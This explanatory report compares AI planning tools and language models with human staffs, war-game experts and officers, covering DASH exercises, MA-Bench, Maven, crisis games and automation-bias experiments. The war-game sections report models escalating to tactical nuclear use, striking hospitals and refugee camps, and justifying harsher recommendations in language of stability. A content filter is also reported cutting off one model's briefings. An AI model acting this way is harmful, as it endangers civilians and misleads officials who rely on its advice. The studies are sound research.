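None of Henley's three releases names the judges or mentions hiding the source of a plan from them. Hiding it during the exercise would have been difficult, because one side submitted plans within seconds and the other after a quarter of an hour.

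### From one step to thirteen

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody caught its mistakes, only about 67 per cent of the plans would be free of errors ($0.97^{13} \approx 0.67$). Errors in real systems aren't independent, and some would be harmless, but a high score on one step is still weaker evidence of a reliable plan than it seems.

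In a May 2026 experiment, the Air Force began linking steps, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Tools from different companies identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them and generated courses of action, each passing its results to the next. One battle manager said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said early trends again showed faster decisions, but analysis of the data was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later exercise in which researchers also collected data on the operators' workload.

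### Fourteen students against two

The US Army's Command and General Staff College ran a land-warfare planning comparison in which 14 students worked as a traditional staff and two others used AI agents (Weist and Kepley, 2026, *Enhancing Mission Analysis*). Both teams carried out mission analysis, in which a staff reads its orders and the intelligence and defines the problem before proposing any course of action. Each team had to produce a briefing with a problem statement, a mission statement, lists of tasks and constraints, and an assessment of the enemy and the terrain.

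The pair built their agents on a Palantir platform. One agent read all the scenario documents and the relevant Army manuals. Another did the intelligence work from the intelligence annex, the base order and doctrine. A third combined their results and wrote the problem and mission statements, and a fourth turned everything into slides. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so current models might do better.

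The 14 students took about five hours, although the times given for each part add up to five and a half. The pair took two hours, including one spent setting up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the students spent about 70 person-hours and the pair spent four. The AI briefing reached "60% equivalence" to the human one, or 90 per cent when slides that relied on graphics were excluded. The intelligence section reached only 30 per cent, because the agents could describe a map of obstacles but not draw one.

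These percentages measure how closely the AI's products resembled the human staff's, because Weist and Kepley defined 100 per cent as an exact match. An AI briefing would therefore score lower if it improved on the students' work and higher if it repeated their mistakes. Weist and Kepley judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but the percentages can't reflect this. They don't say who scored the products or whether the scorers knew which team had written each one.

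It was also a single trial. The article does not identify the two students, but Kepley was a student at the college and has a master's degree in data science. If he was one of the two, other officers might need more than an hour to set up four agents.

The AI briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments. Weist and Kepley traced these omissions to the agents' instructions. A commander could add the missing elements to the instructions, but someone would first have to notice their absence from a briefing that otherwise reads well.

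### A standard without a human score

Omissions are also the main weakness of much newer models. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis. Most of the team work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI software to the American military. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good briefing. They finalised the requirements before any model was tested.

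The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the 16 main models, answers met 58 per cent of the requirements stated outright in a single document, 49 per cent of those that involved combining several facts and 33 per cent of those that the reader had to infer. At least six in ten failures were plain omissions. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5 three times cited a table naming seven partner governments but wrote only "willing regional partners", which does not tell a staff which governments to ask for bases or overflight rights.

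The models also made errors of commission, three to five in each briefing, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A content filter cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence in all its briefings on one crisis and in four of five on another. A headquarters that relied on that model would have had no briefing in those cases.

A computer model marked the briefings, after four qualified planners had marked a sample of 190 items for comparison. The planners split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If trained planners differ this much over detailed pass-or-fail questions, they probably differ at least as much over whether a whole plan is "viable", so different judges could produce different DASH percentages.

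No human staff took the MA-Bench test because, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain, a planning team would need a week or more to write one briefing. It is therefore unknown whether a good staff would score above or below 62 per cent. The Air Force did compare people with software, but it did not publish a detailed marking standard like MA-Bench's.

A human staff and a language model can also miss the same thing. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a crisis exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which students drafted a response to a Chinese cyber-attack without considering Taiwan. The scenario and the students' papers didn't mention it, and the AI system didn't raise it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. In another game that month, the same system's first plan ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to discover this. A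 delay that long outweighs the seconds that software saves in writing a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, wrote that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which handled targets that might soon move or disappear. That cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history, had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used roughly 20 people for the work.

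Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied how the Army and its contractors developed the system. She and her colleagues interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, without attributing quotations, and watched one development exercise. She gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance". It could mean the number of targets in a day, the time from detection to firing or the share of correct identifications, and a unit might match the old cell on one of these and fall far short on another.

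The two cells also had different jobs. The corps was running exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war against an enemy who hid and shot back. Satellites, networks and computers improved in the two decades between them, so some of the reduction in staff would have come without AI. The figure of 20 excludes the people who worked on the software. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and when soldiers noticed that its algorithms performed worse in bad weather, some of the companies' engineers improved them.

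In a controlled comparison, two teams of 20 would work through the same targets on the same day, one with Maven and one without, and judges would check the accuracy of their identifications as well as their speed. Bloomberg reported results from a small part of such a test in 2024. The corps's human analysts scored 84 per cent at recognising tanks, while Maven's algorithms scored about 60 per cent.

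Palantir's Chad Wahlquist, Maven's chief architect, has repeated the claim in a broader form. In an interview that Sandboxx News quotes in *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, he said he had seen statistics in which "normally we would have 2,000 intelligence officers" and "now that's 20". Probasco had written about staff members in a unit during exercises, whereas Wahlquist refers to intelligence officers and sounds as if he is describing how American forces now work. He is also describing his own company's product.

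Maven probably lets a small team handle many more targets, since it removes a lot of copying between systems. But Probasco also reports that the Army hopes units will make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split that work equally and only one person reviewed each target, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What a workable plan leaves open

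Crews in DASH-2 received targets that someone had already identified, so the exercise did not test whether they or the software could spot a false positive. A plan to attack a supposed fuel depot is workable if the aircraft have the range, the weapon suits the target and the timing fits the commander's intent, even if the tanks actually hold drinking water.

The results barely address lawfulness. The developers in DASH-1 had to keep their recommendations within limits such as the rules of engagement, but Cannon gave no separate score for compliance. Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time and routes among the factors the DASH-3 tools considered, but did not mention civilians. A tool could treat a collateral damage estimate as another numerical input, but none of these exercises tested anyone's judgement of proportionality.

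The information in the exercise was also accurate. The DASH-3 briefing gave the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target, and both the people and the tools could rely on it. A real enemy would try to make such figures wrong. The best tools' great advantage in Las Vegas was perfect recall, but a tool with perfect recall of its briefing will also reproduce any false information in it. People are often deceived too, so a test that included false information could favour either side.

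The exercises ended before the decision to strike. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager's job is to prepare options for the general, and that he wants computers to produce the best possible set. The published results don't show whether a general with 300 options chooses better than one with three, or how often either general would decide that the depot wasn't worth attacking.

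## Language models and experts compared in crisis decisions

Researchers use crisis games to study the decision whether to fight, which the Air Force exercises left out. Players act as a country's leaders or senior advisers in an invented confrontation and choose the country's next steps. Officers and officials have played such games for decades. A language model can also play as a leader or adviser, because the games consist mostly of written briefings and lists of options.

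### How a crisis game becomes a test

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and five colleagues built a game that later researchers have adapted. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, eight copies of a language model each represent a country with its own identity and history. The game opens with an invasion, a cyber-attack or a neutral situation. The copies respond to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 permitted actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. Another model describes the consequences.

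A fixed list of actions lets researchers count the answers without interpreting them. It also limits what they can find out, because a player can't propose a compromise that the designers didn't think of, and a list with many kinds of attack makes players more likely to choose one.

Researchers then turn the actions into an escalation score. One method subtracts the number of conciliatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. A team that moves warships closer, calls up reserves and opens talks would score 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a team that only opens fire. Another method places every action on a ladder, with perhaps 0 for standing still and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Averaging these scores across games can hide the worst outcome. Ten games that all stop at 100 have the same average as nine that stay at 0 and one that ends in nuclear war.

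A language model picks its words partly at random, so researchers have to play the same game many times. If a model starts a nuclear war in a share $p$ of its games, the chance of seeing no nuclear war in $n$ games is $(1-p)^n$. For a model that starts one in 1 per cent of games, that chance is about 45 per cent after 80 games and 5 per cent after 300.

Rivera's team found that every model they tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025. No people played Rivera's game, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less than the models.

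### 214 experts and three old models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was the first in-depth comparison of language models and experts in a war game. Its 214 human participants had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia. They worked in 48 teams, advising the American president as members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities are, in order, protecting American service members, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation.

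In the first of two moves, the teams chose a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training varied between briefings. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned how to deal with a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. The game offered 21 possible actions, and the designers made sure that none was the best answer.

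The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now long out of date. Each model received descriptions of six players and simulated the whole team at once, writing their discussion and giving their decision. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each version of the instructions.

A statistical test found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The counts also give every action equal weight. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the most matches, but it was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

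All three models also differed from the experts by choosing "hold fire unless fired upon" more often and by favouring an increase in American arms production in the second move. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the new weapon, but only to select targets.

Adding the president's priorities to the briefing changed the models' choices in ways that a user might not expect. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation, and GPT-4 became less likely to choose either of two orders to hold fire. These choices may still have been consistent with the priorities, since protecting sailors came first and shooting early might serve that aim. All the human teams saw the priorities, so it is unclear whether adding them would have changed people's choices in the same way.

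The more simulated discussion the models wrote, the more aggressive their choices became, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' choices but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the simulated advisers, who made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion.

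Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change any model's choices. This suggests that such a model may be poor at imitating a particular leader, although written instructions did steer a model of similar age in DARPA's triage research.

The experts were somewhat less likely than the models to turn aggressive after a de-escalatory first move. Human teams did so in their second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The human figure is uncertain enough that GPT-4 may not differ from the experts.

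These gaps show that a president who replaced these experts with one of these models would have received different advice, and that the difference would have depended on the model and the wording of the request. The models' advice was not necessarily worse, because the game has no right answer and human groups have hawkish biases of their own.

### Newer models and student teams

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) tested six much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, but compared them with MBA students. The four simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation. In every round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. The models received the same reading material and lists.

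In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in between 25 per cent (Grok 4.1) and 54 per cent (Gemini 3) of cases. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the same as the 17 to 33 per cent expected from picking at random among three to six options. The students' choices are a weak standard for comparison, though. Judging by the number of decisions, only one group played each role, and a second group might not have agreed with the first much more often than the models did.

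The students and the models all chose more severe actions in the second round. The students shifted moderately, and Gemini and Claude were among the models that shifted furthest. The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, so an official who read only the explanations could miss that the recommendations had become harsher.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares language models in a simulated dispute over Greenland with the people who made decisions in superpowers' territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. To make the comparison, it matches the eight actions available to the models with categories in a database of international crises. The historical decisions had real consequences, but none of the people who made them faced the crisis given to the models.

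### Civilian targets on the menu

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's game to study which targets models attack. Six countries, all run by the same model, fight an air conflict over 14 turns, and each chooses three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions are strikes. Five hit military targets such as an airbase, five hit sites with both military and civilian uses such as a railway station, and the other five hit a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 games each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in three regional settings that made little difference to the results.

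Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its games and averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per game. The figures were about a third and 1.50 for GPT-4o, and about a sixth and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Each game involves 252 choices of action ($6 \times 14 \times 3$), so even Llama 3.1 picked a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Random picks would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per game. The models clearly tended to avoid these targets, but the law of war prohibits even occasional deliberate attacks on hospitals.

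Drinkall also gave every civilian and dual-use site an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks for each type. A railway station counted as 30 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average for the models' strikes on these sites rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These numbers are only a rough guide to relative harm, since the actual toll would depend on things like the time of day. Drinkall compares them with the threshold of 30 expected deaths at which American forces required higher approval for a strike during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. All five civilian targets were above that threshold.

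Half the actions on the list are strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, as Drinkall acknowledges. The study also has no human baseline. Presumably few officers would pick "refugee camp" from the list, but the study did not test this. All the targets were also labelled accurately. A model that never attacked anything labelled a hospital or a school could still have recommended striking the school at Minab, because it was mislabelled.

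### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the action one to three steps on this scale, and only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

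In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Strategic strikes, which target the enemy's homeland, were much rarer.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
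| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are based on 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, when the game raised the lower steps it had chosen.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's ladder, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, it typically peaked at 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it cautious. However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

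No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules explain at least part of it. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a concession automatically loses territory. The briefings also described one of the leaders as having a high tolerance for risk, and at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. People trying to win this game would also have had good reason to escalate.

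Payne's games had no human players. He compares the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders did not act under the rules of his games. Games with human players offer a closer comparison. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American crisis games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Those games had different rules from Payne's, so the contrast is only suggestive.

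In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead of a contest. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. They varied the countries and wording and ran each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM-4.7's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini had the highest share of answers choosing not to escalate (58 per cent), but also the highest share choosing nuclear use (1.9 per cent).

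These rates are much lower than Payne's, partly because they are measured per decision rather than per game. Payne's open-ended games lasted about 22 turns on average. A model that used a nuclear weapon in 1.9 per cent of independent decisions would do so at least once in about a third of games of that length ($1 - 0.981^{22} \approx 0.34$). The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's games having an opponent that also escalates and a reward for winning.

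Jensen and colleagues also measured consistency across five runs, which all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may reflect that country's real situation or merely what people write about it. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark used no human comparison group in its questions or scoring.

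### A memo on attacking Iran

After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in February 2026, Alex de Waal, a professor at Tufts University, asked Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have written beforehand. He asked for 2,000 words on the possible outcomes and risks of joining an Israeli attack that began with the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, and told Claude to use only public material dated 26 February or earlier. He published the result in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*

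Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. It predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz, activate allied armed groups and strike American and Gulf facilities. It gave rapid political collapse in Iran a probability of 10 to 15 per cent, a prolonged regional war 40 to 50 per cent, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners 35 to 45 per cent. It put the probability of a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guard close to zero. It also warned that Israel and the United States had different goals and had to settle whose target list to use before the operation started.

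This advice is sensible, and a president would have benefited from reading it, but the test is seriously flawed as a comparison with human advisers.

Claude had no secret information, while the real advisers could read intelligence on Iran's forces and leadership. That intelligence might have made them more pessimistic than the memo or given them reasons for confidence that the public lacked. A model limited to public sources could also do well only because those sources happened to be right.

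Hindsight is harder to rule out. De Waal confirmed that all the memo's sources dated from 26 February or earlier. But if the model's training data included text written after the attack began, the model could have used it without citing it. Whoever wrote the prompt also knew what had happened. They named the opening move, asked for risks and specifically asked how Iran would retaliate. An adviser in February had to think of those questions first, and the president might instead have asked how to make the attack succeed.

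De Waal reports one memo from one prompt. Jensen and colleagues found that models often change their answers when asked the same question again, so a second memo might have had quite different probabilities. Asking the model for the case in favour of attacking would also have been a useful check, because if it can produce an equally strong case for either side, its memo isn't much of a judgement.

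The memo's forecasts are also difficult to score. Two of its scenarios, a prolonged war and stronger hardliners, can both happen, yet together they accounted for 75 to 95 per cent of the probability. One war also can't show whether "40 to 50 per cent" was the right number. Testing that would require many forecasts at about that level, to see whether roughly 45 per cent of them came true.

Finally, nobody outside the administration knows what the human advice was. De Waal says he doesn't know what Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, told President Trump, or whether Trump took notice of it. Rubio's staff may have written much the same memo. If they did, Trump overruled good advice, and replacing the adviser with software would have changed nothing.

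A fairer test would start before the outcome was known. Officials and a model would receive the same briefing on a developing crisis and write down their forecasts and recommendations, which would stay sealed until the crisis was over. The model would answer many times, with the prompt worded in several ways. After a few dozen crises, researchers could begin to compare the model's answers with the officials'. Governments could run such a test in secret, and perhaps some already do.

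### Whether games predict real conduct

All the studies of invented crises face the objection that the players' decisions have no real consequences. Fear of nuclear war weighed on Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and experts in a game don't feel it. They may be bolder than they would be in office, or more careful because colleagues are watching. The results of games have sometimes resembled later events. In Sigma II, a game American officials played in 1964, bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in, much as the real bombing later failed. Such examples may make games seem more predictive than they are, because people remember the ones that came true.

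The worry with models is somewhat different. They have learned from a great deal of Cold War strategy and war fiction, and may respond to an invented crisis by continuing the story the way such stories usually go. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that its main aim is not to claim that models behave like human decision-makers or states. Models might also behave differently in a headquarters than in tests, because an officer would ask open questions instead of giving them a list of options, the files would be secret, and engineers might have retrained the model for military use.

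The objection that war games differ from real crises is in one respect weaker for models than for people. A model receives text both in a game and in a headquarters, and has no career or family at risk in either. For a model, the two settings differ mainly in what the text contains, and testers can narrow that difference by using real formats, realistic files and the instructions that the fielded system will have.

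Payne answers the objection by pointing out that models can play thousands of games, which would be prohibitively expensive with people. Lamparth and colleagues needed 214 experts to fill 48 teams, while 80 more simulated games took only computing time. Running many games is the only practical way to find rare behaviour, such as a nuclear strike in one game out of a hundred. Payne's own 21 games are far too few for that, as he more or less concedes.

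However, repeating a game doesn't make it more like a war. If the rules reward escalation, ten thousand games will measure the effect of that reward very precisely. The 380,000 answers are also not independent evidence, because answers to the same scenario resemble one another. Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the scenario as their unit of analysis, which leaves 151 units. Adding scenarios written by different experts would strengthen the result more than adding runs.

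Repeated runs are more convincing when testers change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, that counts against the system even if the game is unrealistic, because sound advice doesn't depend on the order of a list. The same test is hard to run on people. An expert who answers a question five times in one afternoon will remember their first answer, so nobody knows whether human advisers would do better than 43 per cent.

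## How officers respond to an AI recommendation

An AI decision-support system that recommends the wrong building does no damage until somebody approves the attack. The number of wrong strikes therefore depends on the approving officer as well as on the software:

$$\text{wrong strikes} = N \times e \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of recommendations, $e$ is the share of them that are wrong, and $a$ is the share of the wrong ones that staff approve. For example, if software recommended 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them were wrong, and staff approved half of the wrong ones, there would be 50 wrong strikes. With 10,000 recommendations and the same rates, there would be 500.

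The rates probably wouldn't stay the same. With 500 hours, the staff could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, but only three minutes on each of 10,000. If they then caught only a fifth of the mistakes, there would be 800 wrong strikes.

Better software can also make people less careful. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 10 to 5 per cent, but the staff come to trust it so much that they catch none of the errors. There would still be 50 wrong strikes in every 1,000 recommendations. In a 2016 review of the research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people showed more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

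Rejecting good advice can also do harm. If the staff turned down 40 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, 360 lawful targets would escape attack, and some of them might be launchers about to fire. The formula does not count these targets, or any that the software missed and nobody else looked for.

### West Point cadets and an aircraft puzzle

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a nine-country survey run in 2022, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only survey respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

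Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured picture. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main results cover only trials with AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

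| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on right AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

In the first row, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials and the public in 143 of 1,592. Both totals include trials in which the advice was right. The second row excludes those trials, which roughly doubles the rates. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

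Even the second row understates the final errors. When a cadet's first answer was wrong and the wrong advice agreed with it, the final answer was also wrong, but this did not count as automation bias. The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds. If they did as well in the timed rounds, about 23 per cent of the wrong advice agreed with a mistake they had already made, and another 8 per cent led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. Roughly 31 per cent of the wrong advice would then have ended in a wrong identification, which is closer to $a$ in the formula. For the public, the same estimate gives about two-thirds, mainly because they were right only 52 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing.

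Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, but it probably includes many cadets who agreed with the advice. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519. The published count covers almost the same number, 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and changed nothing would then count as having rejected it. If the count excluded those trials, the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

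They also cite Iran Air 655 as a real case of aversion and say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner. According to Fogarty's inquiry, the system could not distinguish between types of aircraft, though the crew did disregard the altitude it displayed.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were reliable, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who responded the same way to a vendor's claim of extensive testing would trust the system too much if the claim were false.

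This puzzle is very different from reviewing a target folder. The cadets could check an aircraft's tail by looking at it, but nobody can tell from a satellite picture whether a tank holds fuel or drinking water. They also gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a queue of nominations usually sees the recommendation first. The cadets were volunteers, about 22 years old, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The comparison with the public is also weak, because the two surveys were three years apart and attitudes to AI may have changed. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the difference but don't claim to have proved it.

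### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

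A reader summarised parts of the paper in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiments. According to the comment, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data behind each recommendation, and men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is accurate, the choice of approving officer, as well as the choice of software, could affect how many strikes are approved.

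The result is evidence against the common assumption that officers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but it is weaker evidence about how carefully they check. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the targets that analysts propose and 85 per cent of those that software proposes. They would clearly prefer human intelligence but still approve nearly everything, perhaps with little checking. Preferring the human source isn't necessarily an error, since the analysts might deserve more trust. To find $a$, researchers would have to include targets they knew to be wrong and count how many officers approved.

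### Labels that changed nothing, and trust on paper

The Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, varied whether the AI was right. In it, 81 trainee officers watched short films and acted as gunners protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. A stranger appeared in each film, and the trainees could click to shoot, but their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none.

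The software's labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions, but the object the stranger held had a large one. In one series of films, the published coefficients imply that trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when he carried a rifle and about 29 per cent when he carried a camera. The trainees were evidently shooting at people with cameras even when the software labelled them correctly. If the labels had been reliable, following them more closely would have saved lives in those films.

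The trainees may have ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them that labels might be wrong. They could also see the stranger for themselves, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. An officer approving a target from a folder has only second-hand information. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

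In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a case at once to measure how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they would trust it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

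Average trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise technology to 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest toll. Regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia also had the technology made little difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

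These opinions are sensible, but officers gave them after Lushenko had told them the technology's precision and death toll. An officer deciding whether to approve a real strike doesn't know how many civilians it will kill. An officer who sincerely reports distrusting AI on a questionnaire may also still approve its 200th recommendation of the day without opening the target folder.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

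The accounts of Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, describe much less scrutiny than the experiments would suggest. Yuval Abraham's sources said that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. An officer doing this would catch the error if a woman had been wrongly marked as a militant, but not if a male civil-defence worker had been. One officer could check the reported 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours to spend half an hour on each.

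The army said that Abraham's magazine had exaggerated the role and impact of such tools, according to Responsible Statecraft. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the army's principle is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The principle and the reports can both be true, because a commander who looks at a name for 20 seconds still makes the final decision.

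Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation and say that Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But that choice could also explain quick approvals, since an officer would have little reason to spend longer on a name whose score was above the level commanders had accepted.

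The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes David Kovar, a specialist with American defence contracts, as saying that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. Kovar is an outsider, and the officers who spoke to Abraham said they did check targets, if only briefly.

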